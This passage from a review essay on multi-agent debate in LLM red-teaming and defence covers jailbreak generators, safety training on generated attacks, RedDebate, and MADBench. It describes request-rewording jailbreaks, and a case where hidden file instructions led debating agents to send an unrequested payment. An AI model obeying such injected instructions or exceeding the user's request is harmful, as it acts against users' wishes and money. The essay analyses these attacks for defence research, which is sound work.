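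Criticism has better support. Kang and colleagues' results and the reversed ranking in Adversarial Reasoning both suggest that good criticism helps an attacker, but in each case the critic had evidence from the target. Criticism among debaters without such evidence could help much less.

The rules of the debate may also matter. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that debaters who compete write misleading messages to win, while debaters who seek consensus discard useful disagreements. Their protocol, which rewards agents for being informative, did better than earlier protocols at tasks such as finding errors. HarmTransform seeks consensus, and ADJ and D2D set two sides against each other, so a failure by any of them wouldn't prove that debate can't work. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of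 141 studies, finds that researchers have mostly adopted the same narrow design by convention, without systematic comparison.

A modest change to HarmTransform would separate the three explanations. An experiment could keep all eight calls and vary only the personas and what the three debaters read before their second statements:

| | Reads only its own first statement | Reads the others' statements |
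|---|---|---|
| Same persona for all | Extra calls | Extra calls and criticism |
| Different personas | Extra calls and diversity | Full debate |

Comparing the top-left version with a single rewrite would show how much the extra calls help. Comparing the columns would show the effect of criticism, and comparing the rows the effect of diversity. The debaters in the left column would have less to read, so they should also receive statements of the same length from a debate about an unrelated request. A fifth version should use the four rewrites with four intent checks described above, because that is the obvious way for a single attacker to use the same budget.

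All five versions would send the target one request. A second experiment could compare them with PAIR and TAP, giving each method the same number of queries and letting it read the target's replies. In both experiments, the researchers should choose the settings on separate requests, use a target from a different developer than the attacker, and have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

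The test would need more requests than Zhu used. If debate changes the outcome as often as in his case study (14 of 50 requests), it would need about 150 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 12 points, and about 1,400 to have the same chance of detecting a gain of 4 points, as in his case study. Safe-RLHF has more than enough requests for that. Running all five versions on 1,400 of them would take 56,000 short calls before judging, which is well within the means of most research groups.

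## What can defenders do with debate?

Developers can train a model on jailbreaks found through debate, even if a simpler attacker would have found them with fewer resources. The best evidence for training on generated attacks comes from X-Teaming, which doesn't use debate. Models can also debate as a defence, by criticising one another's answers to harmful requests. This has made answers safer in some experiments and more harmful in others.

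### From an attack to a safer model

The developer first discards rewritten requests that no longer ask for the same thing as the original. It then pairs each remaining request with a safe reply, usually a refusal, and trains the model on the pairs. Finally, it tests the model on attacks not used in training and on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The filter matters because a refusal is the right answer only if the request is still harmful. In Zhu's test of HarmTransform, 27 of 100 rewritten requests had lost their harmful intent. Without a filter, more than a quarter of the training pairs could train the model to refuse innocent questions, such as how to repair a fallen stop sign. Filtering raises HarmTransform's eight calls per request to about eleven per usable example, not counting the checks themselves.

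The final tests are needed because a model can learn to recognise only one style of attack. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on SafeMTData, a set of safety conversations from the developers of ActorAttack. ActorAttack's success rate was 21.4% on this model, compared with 79.0% on the ordinary version, and Crescendo's was 12%, compared with 60%. A developer who had tested only these two attacks would have thought the problem was mostly solved, but X-Teaming succeeded on 91.8% of requests, slightly more than its 85.5% on the ordinary version.

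No debate-based attack study appears to have trained the target model on the prompts it generated. Zhu designed HarmTransform to supply training data but measured only the rewritten requests. ADJ's white-box version trains the attacker and the defender but leaves the target unchanged. The D2D experiments put defences around the fact-checking model, but these did little to stop D2D. Huang and colleagues also usefully checked the defences for side effects, and report that the model largely kept its ability to answer ordinary factual questions.

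### Training on X-Teaming's conversations

Rahman and colleagues trained models on attacks from their own system, X-Teaming. They ran it on 10,000 harmful requests in 13 risk categories, which produced 30,000 conversations averaging about five turns. Where an attack had worked, they replaced the harmful reply with a refusal. They released the dataset as XGuard-Train.

They then trained Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B on 14,000 of these conversations mixed with general training data. For comparison, they trained other copies on the general data alone or on the general data mixed with SafeMTData. The table shows the results for Qwen.

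| Training data | X-Teaming success | ActorAttack success | Grade-school maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 79.2% | 21.4% | 70% |
| With SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% | 33% |
| With XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% | 63% |

Each safety dataset worked best against the attack from the same developers. XGuard-Train roughly halved X-Teaming's success rate but lowered ActorAttack's by only 3 points. On Llama, however, XGuard-Train cut ActorAttack's success rate from 44.0% to 18.9%, so some of the protection carried over to an attack that wasn't the source of its training data.

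X-Teaming's success rates against Llama are harder to interpret because the paper reports two sets. Its text gives 49.1% after training with SafeMTData and 22.6% with XGuard-Train, but its table gives 93.7% and 52.2%. The table's figures are labeled as coming from attacks with the larger limits of 50 plans and ten turns, so the lower ones probably come from the standard limits. If so, raising the limits more than doubled the attack's success rate against the same XGuard-Train model. The paper's headline improvement of 28.3% matches the lower figures. It is the relative drop in the average success rate of X-Teaming and ActorAttack, from 29.0% with SafeMTData to 20.8% with XGuard-Train.

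The training also reduced Qwen's accuracy on grade-school mathematics, by 7 points with XGuard-Train and 37 with SafeMTData, while Llama lost little or nothing with either. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, the error rate rose from 24.0% to 28.0% for Llama and fell from 34.9% to 27.8% for Qwen. The paper lists these errors among its attack success rates and doesn't separate refusals of harmless requests from answers to harmful ones, so it is unclear whether the training made either model overcautious.

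HarmTransform's requests could go through the same procedure. Their value as training data would depend less on their success rate than on whether they expose weaknesses missed by attacks that use less compute. A fair test would train one model on debate-generated requests and another on the same number of single rewrites, then attack both with a third method.

### RedDebate: learning from unsafe answers

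In *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026), three small models debate their answers to each harmful request for three rounds, including their opening answers. The classifier Llama Guard then labels every answer safe or unsafe. If any answer is unsafe, a language model writes a short lesson about what went wrong, and the system stores it for later debates.

The researchers tried three forms of debate. In one, the models comment on one another's answers. In another, a "devil" challenges each answer and an "angel" supports it. The most effective form adds a Socratic agent, which asks the debaters to justify their answers.

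The debaters were also tested with several kinds of memory for storing lessons. The text version finds the five stored lessons most relevant to a new request and adds them to each debater's prompt. Another version trains the debaters on the lessons each time ten new ones accumulate. The guardrail version turns the lessons into rules that reject matching requests before the debaters see them.

The table shows the share of unsafe answers on two benchmarks. HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, while CoSafe places such requests in a dialogue. Group A consists of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5 mini, and group B of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

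| Method | HarmBench, A | HarmBench, B | CoSafe, A | CoSafe, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 38.7% | 44.4% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Self-revision | 32.9% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Self-critique with written rules | 15.4% | 8.3% | 8.1% | 11.2% |
| Socratic debate | 21.0% | 28.9% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Debate with text memory | 15.2% | 6.4% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Debate with guardrail memory | 3.6% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.8% |

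The paper's headline reductions of 17.7% for debate alone and 23.5% for debate with text memory are percentage-point drops in unsafe answers for group A on HarmBench. The relative reductions were 46% and 61%.

Debate clearly did better than self-revision. But on HarmBench, a single model that criticised its answers using human-written rules did better than debate without memory. Much of the gain on that benchmark therefore seems to come from specific guidance, which either people or earlier debates can supply. A single model with access to RedDebate's stored lessons would be a more informative comparison, but the main results don't include one.

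Asad and colleagues tried to match the computation used by debate and self-critique. Each debater produced about 2,100 tokens per turn and a self-critiquing model about 1,350, so the researchers gave the self-critiquing model extra revisions until the totals were similar. Debate still produced fewer unsafe answers. The debaters presumably had their memory in this test, since without it they do worse than self-critique on HarmBench.

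Sampling more answers is very useful to an attacker, but it did little for the defender, who needs every answer to be safe. When each model in group B wrote five independent answers, 42.7% were unsafe on average, about the same as with three. Even a judge that always found a safe answer if there was one among the five would have failed on 29.7% of requests, and a defender with such a judge could simply block the unsafe answers.

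Some of RedDebate's improvement may be specific to Llama Guard, because the same classifier flags the answers that need a lesson and measures the result. The researchers compared the classifier's judgments with human labels on a sample of answers and found it reliable. But Llama Guard 3 agreed with people no better than chance on HAJailBench, so its reliability seems to depend on the answers being judged.

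The guardrail results also need careful interpretation because the memory grows as the system works through the benchmark, so rules learned from early requests can block similar ones later. Asad and colleagues report that the lessons also helped on new data, including disguised requests, and that models with memory still refused few harmless questions.

Debate also revealed failures that a single question would have missed. Llama and Phi sometimes answered safely at first, then unsafely after questions or comments from other agents. Ending each debate as soon as all three answers were safe would have cut the number of answers by nearly half, but it would also have removed some of the failures the system learns from. When the researchers tried it, the error rate with text memory rose from 16.0% to 17.8%.

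### When debate makes answers more harmful

The unsafe answers in RedDebate's discussions point to a wider problem, that agents can push one another toward safer or less safe answers. Chern, Fan and Liu (2024) measured this influence in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, using models from the Llama-2 and GPT-3 families. They scored the toxicity of the models' answers to 100 prompts from an earlier red-teaming collection on a scale from 0 to 1.

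One experiment paired an uncensored Llama model, prompted to be harmful, with a safety-trained Llama model. After two rounds of debate, the harmful model's average toxicity fell from 0.62 to 0.43, compared with 0.53 when it reflected alone. But the safety-trained model's toxicity rose from 0.28 to 0.36, so the pair's average fell only from 0.45 to 0.39. In another pair, a harmful GPT-3 model raised its neutral partner's toxicity from 0.20 to 0.67 and became more toxic itself.

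Qi and colleagues tested four debate frameworks with GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that debates produced more harmful answers than a single agent. On a scale from 1 to 5, the single agent's answers to harmful requests averaged 1.22 for harmfulness, while the debates' final answers scored between 1.59 and 2.62. When the researchers rewrote the requests to exploit the debate format, the single agent's score rose to 2.60 and the debates' scores rose to between 2.78 and 3.73.

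Rewriting raised the average score of the most harmful answer in each debate by about 28% in the least affected framework and about 80% in the most affected. The paper's introduction also gives these numbers as a range of increases, but its abstract describes them as a rise in average harmfulness "from 28.14% to 80.34%". Debaters gave more harmful answers than the single agent even before rewriting, but rewriting raised the single agent's score by 113%, so this evidence doesn't show that debaters are more sensitive to rewording.

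Differences in how safe the models were before debate help explain why these results differ from RedDebate's. Without debate, GPT-4o scored 1.00 on one of Qi and colleagues' two datasets, the lowest possible harmfulness score, so debate could not improve it. RedDebate's small models started out giving unsafe answers to about 40% of HarmBench requests, so they had a lot of room to improve. The task probably matters too. RedDebate's agents examine whether an answer is safe, while agents in the other frameworks mainly try to develop a better answer, and a detailed, well-argued answer to a harmful request is worse than a brief one.

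Qi and colleagues suggest monitoring debates for escalating harm or adding an agent responsible for safety, but they didn't test either defence. RedDebate's results make the second idea plausible, though its Socratic agent hasn't been tested on requests written to exploit a debate.

### Debating systems that can take actions

The consequences of a bad debate are more serious if the system can send money or delete files. In MADBench, Liu and colleagues measured how debate changes the effect of an attack, using the ratio

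amplification factor = rate under debate / rate for a single agent.

Debate weakens the attack if the value is below 1 and amplifies it if the value is above 1. The main tests used five GPT-4o debaters, one round of debate and an orchestrator, which gives out the task and makes the final decision.

Debate helped protect answers to factual questions. When the researchers planted false documents in three of the five agents' databases, the attack made 60% of previously correct answers wrong. This was 0.74 times the rate for a single agent, which implies a single-agent rate of about 82%. In one case, three agents named the wrong Nobel laureate, but the orchestrator chose the other two agents' answer because it had better evidence.

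In workspace tasks involving files, email and banking, hidden instructions in a file or message affected the debating system more than the single agent in 11 of 12 comparisons of task errors, unauthorised actions and token use. When the hidden instruction was to read something without authorisation, the debating system took some unauthorised action in 54 of 56 tasks. The single agent did so in 28, a figure calculated from the published factor.

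In one banking case, the user asked only for an address update, but the hidden text told the agents to read an unrelated bill. An agent working alone read the bill and updated the address. In the debate, two of the five agents initially recommended paying the bill as well, and after one round all five did. The orchestrator then sent the payment.

In most comparisons, question-answering systems also took more unauthorised actions under debate, even though their answers were more often correct. Some of these actions were minor; in one case, the orchestrator saved its answer to a file when the user had only asked a question. The measure counts this the same as an unauthorised payment, and it includes actions the system would have taken without an attack. Harm may therefore have increased less than the count.

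MADBench provides little evidence about jailbreaks. The success rate for harmful requests under debate was only 2.38%, so the factor of 0.88 is weak evidence of slight absorption. Both numbers are consistent with two successes in 84 requests with debate and two in 74 without it.

Newer models were much harder to mislead through compromised agents. When three of the five debaters colluded on a wrong answer, they turned 28.3% of correct answers wrong with GPT-4o, 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. The rate of unauthorised actions also fell, from 49% with GPT-4o to 12% with GPT-5 and 7% with GPT-6 Astra. The researchers didn't repeat the workspace attacks with the newer models in this comparison, so the amplification in those attacks may also have fallen.

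### Filtering requests and replies

A developer can also add a classifier without changing the model. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the reply before the user sees it. Rewording is meant to make a request look harmless, so it works directly against an input classifier. An output classifier should be harder to evade, because a reply is useful to the attacker only if it contains something harmful.

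RedDebate's guardrail memory works as an input classifier. It retrieves rules similar to the request, then asks a language model whether any of them really matches. Its lowest error rates come from HarmBench, where the requests are undisguised and therefore relatively easy to recognise. These rates are weak evidence of how well it would catch requests that several models have worked to disguise.

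Output classifiers can disagree about which replies are harmful, so the set of blocked replies could depend on the classifier a defender chooses. When Rahman and colleagues compared verdicts on X-Teaming's attacks, HarmBench's classifier agreed with GPT-4o 84.5% of the time and Llama Guard 3 agreed with it 69% of the time. These figures aren't accuracy rates, because GPT-4o makes mistakes too. A classifier for multi-turn attacks should also read the whole conversation, because each message may look harmless by itself. This is practical, since X-Teaming's successful attacks averaged only about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens, depending on the target.

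False alarms distort a judge's count when successful attacks are rare, and they are also a problem for classifiers. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will block about ten harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. Stricter settings block even more harmless requests, and a study that reports only the share of attacks blocked leaves this out.

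Zhu's experiments didn't test HarmTransform's requests this way, and none of the four defences tested against ADJ was a classifier trained to recognise harmful content. An experiment could run an input classifier on the rewritten requests and an output classifier on the replies, with harmless requests on similar topics as a control. If the output classifier caught most of the replies to rewritten requests that the input classifier had let through, better disguises would matter much less.

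### Should researchers publish attack generators?

Defenders need generated attacks for all of this work, but attackers could use the same tools. Rahman and colleagues released X-Teaming's code, dataset and trained models on terms that limit their use to research and defence. They argue that safety data for multi-turn attacks is scarce and that motivated attackers would probably find the weaknesses anyway.

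Asad and colleagues also released their code, though they recognised that others could misuse automated debate. Chern and colleagues published their code and prompts, but tested only adversarial prompts that were already public and checked a sample of the output for new exploits. Qi and colleagues printed their rewriting templates in the paper with a content warning, which alerts readers to offensive material but doesn't restrict access to the method.

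The best argument for releasing a generator is that a fixed dataset becomes outdated. Llama was still vulnerable to X-Teaming after training on SafeMTData, and a developer with only the older data might not have noticed. Releasing the code also lets other researchers check the results, which is especially useful here because many of the published comparisons are incomplete or inconsistent.

Terms of use won't stop someone who intends to break the law. Developers need time to retrain their models, and they can't update copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Releasing only the training data reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The researchers replaced the harmful replies in XGuard-Train but kept the attacker's messages, some of which worked against a real model.

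The added risk of publishing a tool depends on how much it improves on what is already public. HarmTransform's measured advantage over a single rewrite is small and uncertain, so publishing its code probably gives attackers little help. Publishing a generator that reliably defeats current models would be riskier. Its developers could first give the code to affected companies and independent testers, then publish the results and the evaluation data needed to check them, and release the generator once the companies have had time to respond. This would delay some useful research but let defenders train on the attacks before everyone else could run them.
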